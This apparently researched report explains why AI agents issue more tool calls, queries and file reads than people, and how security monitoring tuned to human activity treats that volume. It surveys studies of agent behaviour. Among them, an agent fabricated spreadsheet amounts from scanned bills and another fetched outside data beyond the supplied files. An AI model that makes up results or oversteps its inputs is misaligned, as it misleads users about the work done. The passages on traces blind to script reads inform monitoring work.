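# Why AI agents make more tool and data calls than people, and what that does to monitoring built for human activity

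## How agent activity is counted and how monitoring judges a rate

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it stops or someone stops it. The actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside functions such as a web search, a file read or a database query. Companies use agents for work that employees used to do by hand, such as answering questions about business data or writing software. The agents often use the same systems as employees, sometimes under the same accounts.

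Security teams already monitor how often each account logs in, queries and downloads, because a sudden rise can be the first visible sign of a stolen password or of an employee copying files to take away. They compare each count with a normal level, which usually comes from people's past activity. An agent on an ordinary task may search and read far more than a person would, but whether it does, and by how much, depends first on what one counts.

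### From one question to many requests

When a manager types "why did sales in California fall?" into a data agent, the agent program puts the question into a prompt with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the prompt to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the outline holds for other agents too. Bolin calls everything between the user's question and the final message a turn, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

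An agent answering the California question would probably start by learning how the database is organized, before querying any sales figures. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, a Berkeley paper on how databases should change to serve agents, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a lack of "grounding": the agent does not know which tables exist, what the columns mean or how the values are written, so it runs queries to find out. Their example is a request to explain why profits on coffee beans in Berkeley were low this year compared with last. When they labelled the steps agents took on database tasks, they found that agents mostly looked at table structures and sample rows first, then at statistics on single columns, and then tried partial and complete answers, though these stages overlapped a good deal. Wrong guesses add more queries. For example, an agent that filters on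 "CA" may get an empty result and then need another query to discover that the database spells out state names.

Commercial products work the same way. Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces* documents a tool that answers questions about company data. To answer a question such as "Why did revenue spike in June 2025?", one of the samples given, the agent runs several queries in SQL, the standard database language, and adjusts its plan after each result. Sun's *Introducing Genie Agent Mode* gives a complete example, in which a user asks what contributed to a spike in reopened support cases in December 2025. The agent confirms the spike, tests customers, products, categories and teams as possible causes, then decides to check for a seasonal pattern, and produces its report after eight queries. The vendor chose this one example for a product announcement, so it illustrates the process but is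 weak evidence of how many queries are typical.

### Four units of counting

"Eight queries" is a count in one of the four units that appear in studies and logs, and writers often switch between them.

A user-interface action is a click, a keystroke or a submitted form. It is the natural unit for people and for agents that operate a screen as a person does. A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside function. It appears in the agent's trace, which is the ordered record of its actions on one task. A backend request is a request as the serving system logs it. Records read are the rows, files or messages that a request returns.

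No fixed ratio connects these counts. One click on a dashboard can send a dozen backend requests, one for each chart. In Codex, a call to the planning tool only updates the agent's own plan and reaches no company system, while one call to the command-line tool can start a script that sends thousands of requests. A single query for the list of tables can return thousands of rows, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a database such as PostgreSQL holds hundreds of internal tables and indexes before anyone has added data. Anyone counting backend requests also has to specify which backend. If the agent makes eight tool calls, one per cycle, the company that hosts the language model receives nine requests, and the sales database logs none of those nine.

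Each unit can be counted per task or per hour, and an agent can have a lower count than a person per task but a higher one per hour. Suppose an employee investigates the California question in half an hour. She opens a dashboard with 12 charts, changes two filters, reloading all the charts each time, and opens a list of 50 orders. An agent does the job in two minutes with eight tool calls. For each call, its database connector sends three requests, one to check permission, one to run the query and one to fetch the result. The hourly figures assume that both continue with similar questions without a break. All the numbers are illustrative.

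| Unit | Employee, per task | Agent, per task | Employee, per hour | Agent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-interface actions | 4 | 1 (the typed question) | 8 | 30 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 8 | 0 | 240 |
| Backend requests | 37 | 24 | 74 | 720 |
| Records read | 482 | 2,340 | 964 | 70,200 |

The employee sends more backend requests per task, but the agent sends almost ten times as many per hour. If the agent receives only one question in an hour, its account logs 24 requests, fewer than the employee's. The count per task depends mainly on how much exploration the question needs. The count per hour depends on speed, how many tasks arrive and how many agents run at once. Liu and colleagues put the theoretical rate of a single agent at hundreds or thousands of requests a second, a figure that reflects how fast the hardware can run a model rather than measurements of agents at work.

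Similar figures need this check too. Databricks reports that another of its agents, Genie Code, averaged 8.3 tool calls per task in the company's own test. That is close to the eight queries in Sun's example, but a tool call may run no queries or several, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Rate limits, thresholds and baselines

The simplest control on volume is a rate limit, a cap on requests per unit of time. A service that allows 100 requests a minute refuses or delays the 101st. The limit applies regardless of who sends the requests or why, and is usually meant to protect capacity and keep one client from crowding out the rest. Services nearly always count backend requests, so the limit applies to those.

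A threshold raises an alert and lets the activity go on. An administrator can set it by hand, or derive it from past activity as the mean plus some number of standard deviations:

T = μ + kσ

Here μ is the average count per hour, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the hourly counts scatter around that average), and k is a number the administrator picks. For an account that averages 60 backend requests an hour with a standard deviation of 20, k = 4 sets the alert at 140 requests an hour. The busy agent in the table would pass that count in under twelve minutes.

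When the alert threshold is k standard deviations above the mean, the share of harmless hours that raise an alert depends on k and on how hourly counts are distributed. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless hours exceed the threshold at k = 2, about 0.13% at k = 3 and about 0.0032% at k = 4. Activity logs seldom fit that pattern, because they tend to have many quiet hours and a few very busy ones. The only upper limit that holds for every distribution is much higher, at 1/(1 + k²), or 5.9% for k = 4. The real rate can be anywhere below that limit, so an administrator has to measure it.

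Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model gave this approach its general form. The model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, matches every new audit record (a log entry for one action) with the right profile, updates the profile as habits change, and reports departures from it. The statistical tests Denning proposed included mean and standard deviation. This method, now called anomaly detection, needs no description of a known attack. Signature detection, the main alternative, looks for patterns specified in advance. Axelsson explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that anomaly detection could catch new attacks and the abuse of legitimate privileges, but that an attacker can also gradually train the system to treat his activity as ordinary.

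User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is the commercial descendant of this approach. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes how the company's security-monitoring service, Sentinel, uses it. Sentinel builds a baseline of normal activity for each user, computer, network address and application, then compares new activity with the account's own history, its peers and the whole organisation. To find a user's peers, it ranks colleagues by shared security groups and mailing lists, gives small groups more weight, and keeps the top 20. Microsoft recalculates the baseline at each use, over a lookback period that varies by activity. Sentinel produces two scores, which Microsoft describes as a rating from 0 to 10 for how unusual a single event is and one from 0 to 1 for anomalous behaviour as a whole.

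Besides these profiles, Sentinel has rules based on volume alone. Microsoft lists an alert for an unusually high number of calls to Amazon's cloud service from one account in a day, compared with the previous 21 days, and another for unusually heavy downloads over a company's remote-access connection, compared with the previous 14 days. It also lists alerts for unusual numbers of successful or failed log-ins.

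The data these systems use reflects human working hours and reading speed. A staff account's history shows busy weekdays and empty nights, so a run of queries at three in the morning looks unusual even when the queries are routine. A person can open and read only so many documents in an hour, which keeps σ small and the threshold low. Liu and colleagues write that databases now handle either intermittent load from people or narrowly targeted load from applications, whereas agents are not limited by human attention or response times.

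The third is that each user has one session at a time. Sentinel's rule for Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail system, trains on a week of activity by non-administrator users, then groups each user's log entries by hour and treats each hour as one session. That is a fair approximation for a person, but if ten agents work under one employee's account, the rule combines their activity in a given hour into a single session. Another Sentinel rule treats regular timing as a warning sign, because connections to an outside address at regular intervals can mean that malicious software is contacting its operator.

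### Why most alerts can be false

A low false alarm rate, the share of harmless observations that raise an alert, does not by itself make alerts trustworthy. Three quantities matter. Let p be the share of observations in which an attack is under way, d the detection rate (the probability that an attack raises an alert), and f the false alarm rate. Real alerts then make up pd of all observations and false ones (1 − p)f, so the probability that a given alert is real is

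P(attack | alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 account-hours (an account-hour is one account watched for one hour), the detector flags 90% of the attack hours, and f is 0.000032, the bell-curve value for k = 4. A company with 1,000 accounts accumulates 10 million account-hours in about fourteen months. The detector flags 90 of the 100 attack hours and about 320 of the 9,999,900 harmless hours, or roughly one harmless hour in 31,000. Only 90 of the 410 alerts, about 22%, are therefore real.

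Raising the detection rate d to 1 only increases the share of alerts that are real from 22% to 24%, while a tenfold rise in the false alarm rate f reduces it to below 3%. The false alarm rate has much more effect because harmless hours far outnumber attacks.

Axelsson made the same argument using audit records as the unit. He imagined a small installation with about two dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the share of records that show an intrusion, p, is 0.00002. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if detection is perfect, and 58% are real at a more realistic detection rate of 0.7. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation has about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only roughly 2% are real. The anomaly detectors he compared all had published false alarm rates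 at least ten times higher than he required. The arithmetic still holds, but those systems date from the 1980s and 1990s, so the comparison is no guide to present products.

The number of false alarms an analyst will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills. Operators there seem to lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even when there were few enough to check each one. The example above is such a case, with fewer than one false alert a day but nearly four in five alerts false. Vendors do withdraw noisy rules. In March 2026, Microsoft discontinued two Sentinel detections for machine-generated domain names, citing the low quality of their results.

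Axelsson raised an objection to applying his figures to anomaly detection. Someone who works for days under a stolen identity leaves far more than ten records, so the detector has more than one chance to notice and the results are less bleak. He also conceded that he used blocks of ten records for convenience and that a proper study would fit the unit to the detector and the type of attack. The choice of unit matters in practice when agents are on the network. In Axelsson's unit, extra harmless activity lowers p, as he foresaw when he wrote that faster computers would produce more audit data while intrusions were unlikely to keep pace. In account-hours, the extra activity leaves p unchanged but raises the count within each hour, and f rises when that count crosses a threshold set for people.

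## Office tasks done by 48 people and four agent systems

A threshold set for people causes trouble only if an agent's count exceeds it, and few researchers have recorded people and agents doing the same work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares them on 16 office tasks. The agents took far fewer actions than the people, mostly because the study counted actions at the computer, and an agent can read a whole folder in one action. Agents may therefore still search and read more than people despite their lower count.

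### How the team recorded the work

Wang and colleagues chose tasks to represent five skills common to 287 computer-using occupations in the United States: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a landing page for a company website. Most came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company with its own file-sharing and messaging sites. A program scored each result at several checkpoints.

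For each of the 16 tasks, the team hired three freelancers with relevant training and current work in the field, which gave 48 human traces. The freelancers could use any software they liked, and 24.5% of their workflows involved an AI tool. The four agent systems were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Each system attempted every task, which gave 64 agent traces.

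A recording program logged the freelancers' mouse and keyboard events, with a screenshot for each. At first, every key press and scroll movement counted as one action, and the average human trace had 5,831.1 actions. The team then merged consecutive key presses into one action, did the same for scrolling, and counted two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click, which reduced the average to 981.1.

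The agent records are less uniform. The team could access OpenHands' actions directly, but ChatGPT Agent and Manus show only a written description of each step and a screenshot. For those two, the team inferred the actions from the descriptions and could time them only to the minute.

Agents averaged 33.8 actions per trace, and people took about 29 times as many. Without the merging, the ratio would have been 173 to 1, so the choice of what counts as one action changed the result about sixfold. Wang and colleagues note that even with merging, a single typing action by a person usually contains a short phrase, while one by an agent can contain an entire file. People also switch between typing and clicking, and each switch starts a new action.

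Agents may have taken fewer actions partly because they gave up early, since they scored 47.3% on average and the freelancers 84.6%. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that both had completed. Agents still took 96.4% fewer actions and 88.3% less time, almost the same as the 96.6% and 88.6% for all tasks.

### One command in place of many clicks

Most of the difference in actions probably comes from agents' use of programs. Wang and colleagues found that agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, including for slides and graphic design. A person making a report opens a word processor, types, selects text and clicks formatting buttons. An agent usually writes the text in a simple markup format and runs a program that converts it into a document. When the team compared the detailed steps, 34.9% of agent steps matched those of people who used programs for the same part of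 the task, and only 7.1% matched those of people who did not.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of eight sighted people, eight blind people using screen readers, and an agent that worked either with a mouse and keyboard or through a screen reader. For recurring patterns of clicks and key presses, the similarity score was 42.8 between the mouse-and-keyboard agent and the sighted users, compared with 86.2 among the sighted users themselves. For broader methods, such as opening or editing a file, the corresponding scores were 73.5 and 76.8. The agent followed much the same procedure as people but spent more of its activity on uninterrupted typing, and it often left out side tasks such as looking for help or closing spare windows.

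The number of actions in these recordings depended heavily on the interface. On the same tasks, the agent took 3.0 times as many actions with a screen reader as without one, and blind people took 2.9 times as many as sighted people. A count of clicks and key presses is therefore a poor measure of how much information a person or agent looked up.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent newer than those of 2025 that also makes frequent use of commands. It can both operate the screen and issue commands, and its developers report that commands made up 40.7% of its actions on a set of desktop tasks and appeared in 92.0% of the tasks. The agent can also send several actions as one batch, so anyone comparing step counts must also decide whether a batch counts as one step or several.

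Typing by people and agents can be counted in the same unit. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had both operate the same text-based programs by keyboard, and counted key presses by one rule. If an agent sends "Abc" in one action, the rule counts four key presses, including one for the Shift key. A 3,000-character script that an agent writes in one action would count as at least 3,000 key presses. That is more than half the 5,831 unmerged actions of an average freelancer, so the gap that Wang and colleagues found would probably shrink a good deal. A key-press count would still leave out whatever the script reads when it runs.

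### Fewer actions per minute, more files per minute

On tasks that both completed, agents took 3.6% as many actions as people, in 11.7% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.31, so agents took roughly a third as many recorded actions per minute as people. This is approximate because it divides one average by another.

Wang and colleagues did not measure backend requests or records read. An example with invented numbers close to the study's percentages shows how those counts can move in the opposite direction.

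Suppose a shared folder holds 400 invoices and the task is to find any that one supplier sent twice. An employee searches the folder for the supplier's name, opens the 25 invoices that come up and compares them. An agent lists the folder, opens one invoice to see the layout, then writes and runs a script that reads every invoice. The script stops at the 120th, which has a different layout. The agent opens that invoice, corrects the script and runs it again on all 400. It then looks at the results, writes a summary, checks it and reports to the user.

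| Illustrative count | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 300 | 11 |
| Time | 50 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Recorded actions per minute | 6 | 1.8 |
| Invoice reads | 25 | 522 |
| Invoice reads per minute | 0.5 | 87 |

The agent takes about one twenty-seventh as many actions as the employee but reads 21 times as many invoices, so whether it does more than a person depends on whether we count actions or invoices read. If employees read an average of 30 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, an alert set four standard deviations above the mean goes off at 90 files. The agent passes that number during the first run of its script. A monitor that counts clicks and commands would register only unusually low activity.

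Much of the extra reading is over-retrieval, which means fetching more information than a task needs. Of the 400 invoices, 375 came from other suppliers, but reading them all was easier than selecting the right ones. If the task were to check every invoice in the folder, the employee would also have to open all 400, and the agent's count per task would be only 1.3 times the employee's. The difference per minute would remain, because the employee would need more than 13 hours at the same pace.

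The agent's own trace may not show the 522 reads either. It contains the commands that ran the script, but the script reads the files in a separate process. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring agents from within the operating system, describes the usual tracing tools as "fundamentally blind" to such activity. Only the file server's log would be certain to include every read.

### When agents take more steps or read the wrong things

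Agents can also take more actions than necessary, especially when they work through the screen. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) listed by hand the fewest steps a person would need for each of 369 desktop tasks and compared the lists with published traces of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This standard is stricter than the office study's, because real employees also take unnecessary steps, so the figures probably overstate the gap between an agent and a person at work.

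Abhyankar and colleagues examined two of the agents, both of which clicked and typed as a person does. For one of them, 23% of errors came from failing to find the right place on the screen, and such errors could add as many as 30 steps to a task. The agents were also slow. One took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the team thought a person with basic computer skills could do in under 30 seconds. Each step required at least one call to a large model, and these calls took longer as the prompt grew. The speed advantage in the office study therefore seems to depend on agents being able to write programs.

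Failures in the office study both raised and lowered the amount of data agents retrieved. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a report from annual company filings supplied by the user. It had trouble extracting numbers from the PDF files, so it searched the web for the filings and used what it found there, which added outside requests that the task did not need. Another agent could not read scanned bills and made up the amounts in its spreadsheet, so its retrieval count would look modest even though it had not really done the task.

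### The same request to an agent and to a search assistant

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, used a far larger sample, though they compared two AI products with each other. Both products come from the AI search company Perplexity. Search answers questions, and Computer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. Users tend to send harder work to the agent, which would skew a direct comparison, so the researchers looked for cases in which the same user had sent nearly the same opening request to both. They turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. This gave 10,000 pairs of sessions from the 90 days after 27 February 2026.

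Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The mean was about 48 times as high and the median about 40 times as high, so a few very long sessions do not explain the gap.

The study's authors have an interest in the result. Three of the four work for Perplexity, and the fourth, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. The study uses the company's own data, includes no rival product, and has not been peer reviewed. PPC Land still considers the matching a sound way to hold the task constant. However, some users may have sent a request to Computer because the answer from Search had disappointed them, in which case the pairs would overrepresent tasks that suit an agent.

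Yang and colleagues also estimated how long the work would take people, but they didn't observe anyone doing it. They put a matched task at 269 minutes for a person using Search and 36 minutes with Computer. They based the first figure on assumptions about how long an experienced person would need for each thing the agent did beyond searching. The second includes 10 minutes for a person to supervise the agent. The estimates don't include how many files or pages a person would have opened.

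The study's one count of tool calls appears in Jeremy Yang's newsletter post, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. It covers calls to connectors, the links through which the products reach outside services. Computer averaged 1.19 connector calls per session, about twelve times Search's average of 0.10. The count includes some calls that carry out actions rather than fetch data, and it excludes ordinary web searches.

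The twelvefold difference arises because Computer used connectors in more sessions and made more calls in each of those sessions. It used a connector in 7.9% of sessions and Search in 1.8%, which is 4.4 times as often. In sessions with connector use, Computer averaged 15.0 calls and Search 5.5, or 2.7 times as many. If the averages for calls and working time cover the same sessions, the comparison reverses again when measured per minute, with Computer making about a quarter as many connector calls as Search because its sessions lasted so much longer.

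The connector calls were also spread unevenly across sessions. More than nine in ten Computer sessions made none, while the rest made about 15 each. A company setting a threshold for one of the connected services would need to allow for several sessions running at once, each making about 15 calls, rather than for the average of 1.19.

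## Agents that query databases

A company database can log every query it receives, so an agent's exploration is easier to count there than in office software. Liu and colleagues traced agents' extra queries to missing knowledge of the database. They use the term "agentic speculation" for running many quick exploratory queries to find out how a question could be answered, along with attempts to answer it. One of their two small experiments followed a single agent query by query, and the other examined many attempts at the same question.

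### What an agent asks before it answers

In the experiment on single agents, OpenAI's o3 model worked on 22 tasks, each of which needed data from two separate databases. In one task, the agent had to clean up customer records in the first database before matching them with the customers' upvotes in the second. The model tried each task twice, producing 44 traces, about half of which ended in a correct answer. The team labelled every action by hand. The traces contained an average of 12.67 SQL queries each.

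*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (Giurgiu and Nidd, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to find unusual delivery delays in a logistics database without knowing the table names. The agent searches the table names for words such as "delivery" and "delay", finds a table named shipments and looks at five rows. From these it infers that two columns hold the expected and actual delivery times. It then subtracts one from the other and averages the result by region. If nothing unusual appears, it may try another table.

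The table below gives a sample query of each kind for this shipping case, next to the averages from o3's traces. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with hints in the prompt.

| Activity | Sample query | Queries per trace | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | `SELECT * FROM shipments LIMIT 5` | 3.44 | 2.95 | −14.2% |
| Exploring columns | `SELECT status, COUNT(*) FROM shipments GROUP BY status` | 3.56 | 2.57 | −27.7% |
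| Attempting part of the query | `SELECT AVG(act_delivery - eta) FROM shipments` | 4.28 | 2.71 | −36.6% |
| Attempting the entire query | `SELECT region, AVG(act_delivery - eta) FROM shipments WHERE status = 'delivered' GROUP BY region` | 1.26 | 1.05 | −16.6% |
| All SQL queries | | 12.67 | 10.38 | −18.1% |

The first sample query returns five rows, which show the column names and the format of the values. The second lists every status in the table, so the agent learns that a finished delivery is marked "delivered" rather than "complete". The third checks that the subtraction works and gives a plausible delay. Only the fourth answers the question, and an analyst who knew the table well could start there.

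Exploration of tables and columns made up 7 of the 12.67 queries, or 55%. Attempts at the entire query made up only 10%.

These figures count SQL queries, which can outnumber tool calls. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026), for example, one call to the lookup tool for the structure and sample rows of three tables would run six SQL statements.

Developers could avoid much of this exploration by putting a description of every table in the prompt, but vendors charge for each token (a fragment of text) that a model processes, so long prompts are expensive. *Agentic NL2SQL to Reduce Computational Costs* (2025) compared that approach with an agent that looked up tables as it needed them. The agent used an average of 3,670 tokens per task with 42 tables and 4,264 with 319 tables. With all the descriptions in the prompt, token use grew almost in proportion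 to the number of tables. On OpenAI's o1 model, the difference in cost was more than $450 per 1,000 tasks. Looking up tables as needed therefore reduces model costs but requires more database queries.

### Hints, table descriptions and memory

To test whether missing knowledge causes the extra queries, Liu and colleagues added hints to the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information. The average number of queries fell by 18.1%, from 12.67 to 10.38. Partial attempts fell most, which suggests that many of them had been wrong guesses about where the data was. The agent still ran almost three queries per trace to explore tables, so the hints replaced only some of its exploration.

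The total is more reliable than the figures for each activity. Without hints, the four activities add up to 12.54 of the 12.67 queries, but with hints they add up to only 9.28 of 10.38. The paper does not explain what the remaining queries were. If some of them belonged to the four activities, the reductions in the table are too large.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier paper. They gave three agents 104 questions about 17 datasets, with five attempts at each question. In the main test, the agents received a description of the tables and hints about faults in the data. The researchers then removed the hints, and later the descriptions too.

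| Average per attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, full information | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| Tool calls, full information | 30.3 | 12.7 | 24.9 |
| Tool calls, no hints | 29.0 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| Tool calls, no hints or descriptions | 37.9 | 15.8 | 34.2 |

The last two rows show that table descriptions reduced tool calls by roughly a quarter for all three agents. The hints had little effect on average, probably because Ma and colleagues warned the agent about problems such as mismatched identifiers, which then took work to fix, whereas Liu and colleagues told it where to look.

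On a dataset of government contracts, Claude made 53.5 tool calls per attempt with the hints and 39.4 without them, and Gemini made 48.9 with them and 22.7 without. Without the hints, the agents never discovered that one of the columns was corrupted, so they stopped sooner and gave wrong answers. A lower count can mean that an agent missed part of the job.

The table probably undercounts database queries by Claude and GPT-5.5. Both worked from a command line, and Ma and colleagues counted a script that only accessed databases as one query, however many SQL statements it contained. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and calculated the answer. Some attempts were also much longer than the averages. Claude averaged 159 tool calls on the question that took it the most work.

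Agents can also get the missing knowledge from earlier runs. *AgentSM* (2026) describes agents that repeat the same basic exploration for each new question, even when they have already answered questions about that database, and proposes that they reuse earlier traces. OpenAI built a memory into the agent its employees use to query company data, and published one example of the effect. When asked for the daily users of ChatGPT's image generator over 30 days, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, but finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with a memory that located the right tables. OpenAI chose the example itself, and reported the time taken but not the number of queries.

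An agent's memory can also become outdated. Liu and colleagues give the example of a stored note that all relevant sales data is in three tables. If someone later adds a fourth, an agent that relies on the note will run fewer queries and may return the wrong answer.

### Fifty attempts at one question

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on BIRD, a benchmark of everyday-language questions that a model must turn into SQL. In one version, several agents attempted a question independently and another agent chose among their answers. In the other, a single agent kept running queries until it judged the results sufficient. Success rose by between 14% and 70% as the number of requests increased, though it is unclear from the text whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

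More attempts still helped the 2026 models. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of Ma and colleagues' questions correctly on a single attempt. When given five attempts, it answered 70% correctly at least once, though a user would need some way to recognise which answer was correct.

Parallel attempts multiply the requests but access little new data, because they repeat much of the same work. A database converts each query into a plan, a series of steps such as reading a table, filtering its rows and calculating an average. Liu and colleagues analyzed 50 attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each BIRD question and broke the plans into sub-plans, each consisting of one step and everything it depends on. Often, less than 10–20% of the sub-plans of a given size were distinct.

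Suppose 50 agents attempt the shipping question, each with one three-step query. They all read the shipments table, and together they use four different filters for finished deliveries and 12 versions of the average. Of the 150 sub-plans, only 17 are distinct, or about 11%. The database logs 50 queries, and if it runs each one in full, it reads the table 50 times. A monitor that counts queries or rows read would show 50 times as many as for one attempt, although the agents read only one table.

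This finding is about repeated operations within queries, but *AgentSM* cites it as showing that fewer than 10–20% of entire traces were distinct. Some of the overlap also arose because all 50 attempts addressed the same question. Agents investigating 50 different explanations for a fall in sales would probably read more varied data.

The overlap can be hard to detect by looking for identical queries. In *Speculative Ad-hoc Querying*, since revised with newer models, Li, Kandula and colleagues (2025) recorded ten sessions in which an agent ran 384 queries to explore a database of scholarly publications. They tested a system that predicted the agent's next query and ran it in advance. It prepared 74 results, but the agent's later queries matched none of them. Their own system instead prepared partial results that several possible queries could share, and 115 of the 384 queries could use one.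 The failed predictions also show that software meant to speed up an agent can add queries the agent never requested.

Most of the agents that Ma and colleagues tested made parallel calls in fewer than 10% of turns, but Gemini sometimes sent as many as 100 calls at once. Giurgiu and Nidd expect hundreds of simultaneous exploratory queries to delay one another, even when each is tiny, because they all need the database's internal list of tables. They offer no measurements of this.

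### Counts from working systems

Companies that run databases have begun to publish figures on agents, though most of them also sell products for agents. MotherDuck's *Agents Don’t Query Like Humans Do* compares queries written in its web interface, which it treats as human, with queries that arrived through its connector for agents. In the latest month, agents ran 29 times as many queries as people, up from 16 times and 6 times in the two months before. In January 2026, people still ran more queries than agents.

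The 29-to-1 ratio depends on how many questions people and agents worked on as well as how many queries each question took, so it does not mean that an agent needs 29 times as many queries to answer a question. The average customer had twice as many agents as human users. The rapid growth probably reflects wider use of agents more than any change in how each agent works.

MotherDuck's other figures compare behaviour more directly. The median delay between queries was 4 seconds for agents and 60 seconds for people. The median query scanned 7,000 rows for agents and 200,000 for people. At these medians, an agent would send 15 queries a minute and scan 105,000 rows, while a person would send one and scan 200,000. The real totals will differ because agents also run some very large queries.

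Some agents run few queries but read a lot of data. In *LLMs Are Good at SQL. We Gave Ours Terabytes of CI Logs*, Luzzardi describes an agent that his company, Mendral, uses to investigate customers' failed software builds. It ran 52,312 queries in 8,534 sessions, or 6.1 per session, although the post gives an average of 4.4. The median session scanned 335,000 rows, and a session at the 95th percentile scanned 940 million.

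Mendral arranged its data to suit its agent. Every log line includes details such as the author, branch and job name, so the agent does not have to find and combine several tables. This may help explain why Mendral's agent needed fewer queries than o3. In the sessions that Li and colleagues recorded, the agent averaged a similarly low number, about four queries for each request from a simulated user. It could use what it had found during earlier requests in the same session. The tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion, but both results fit the idea that agents make fewer queries when they have less to find out about the data.

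Agents may run more queries when databases are faster. In a keynote on the database ClickHouse, Aaron Katz quotes a security engineer at the legal AI company Harvey, who says a typical agent investigation runs dozens of queries. The engineer thinks cutting the wait from 2 seconds to 200 milliseconds lets an agent explore 30 hypotheses instead of 3. Some systems limit the size of each query but not the number of queries. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data, allows each query to scan up to 20 gibibytes, so an agent could scan 1,000 gibibytes by running fifty queries.

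Agents that change data can also leave records of branches, which are separate versions of the database for trying out changes, and rollbacks, which cancel changes. Liu and colleagues report that on Neon, a cloud database, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. They do not specify whether these ratios are per user, per task or in total.

### How people find the right table

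Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their experiment cannot show how many of the 12.67 queries a person would also have run. People also explore when they write SQL. Li and colleagues asked 24 participants to answer two questions about store revenue. One participant, whose session they describe in detail, started with simple queries, inspected the results and then combined the queries into larger ones. Nearly all participants first got one question wrong because they had included sales without a valid store, and had to work out why. The study measured how long people and queries took but did not report the number of queries per person.

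*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared people who wrote their own SQL with people who had a language model write it. The first group explored the tables early and built their queries one clause at a time, while the second left much of the exploration to the model and spent their effort checking its SQL. Some of an agent's exploratory queries may therefore replace ones an employee would have run.

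People also learn about a database in ways that its logs do not record. Bonnie Xu, who works on data tools at OpenAI, described in a talk how hard it was for staff there to find the right table. An employee would ask a data scientist, who would ask an engineer, who did not know either. Finding the answer took three searches through code, two meetings and five Slack threads. An agent without access to those colleagues and conversations has to find more of the answer by querying. The database log then shows many more queries from the agent than from the employee, although both spent much of their effort finding the data.

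Database operators are starting to record the information needed to compare agents fairly with people. Snowflake's *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views* (2026) announces a label in the company's query logs for queries sent directly by an agent. The label covers Snowflake's own agents and outside agents that connect through an account type or login method designated for agents. Queries from an outside agent using an employee's ordinary login would presumably be unlabeled and counted as the employee's.

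## Agents that call tools they do not need

The database agents ran extra queries largely because they lacked facts about the tables. Agents also call tools for questions the model could have answered by itself. In several 2026 experiments, researchers had models answer questions without tools, then offered the models a tool and counted the calls.

### Calls on questions the model could answer alone

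In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a Python interpreter and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the interpreter. The team classed a problem as simple for a model if at least half of its attempts were right, and as complex otherwise.

| Models | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without and with tool | Accuracy on complex problems, without and with tool |
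|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models reached through vendors' interfaces | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2%, 86.4% | 16.4%, 46.0% |
| Four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2%, 89.9% | 18.3%, 29.1% |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8%, 81.3% | 14.1%, 15.6% |

Averaged over the three groups, the models made 0.93 calls per simple problem, only slightly fewer than the 1.03 they made per complex problem. Individual models differed widely. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem, while ReTool-32B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, made 3.09.

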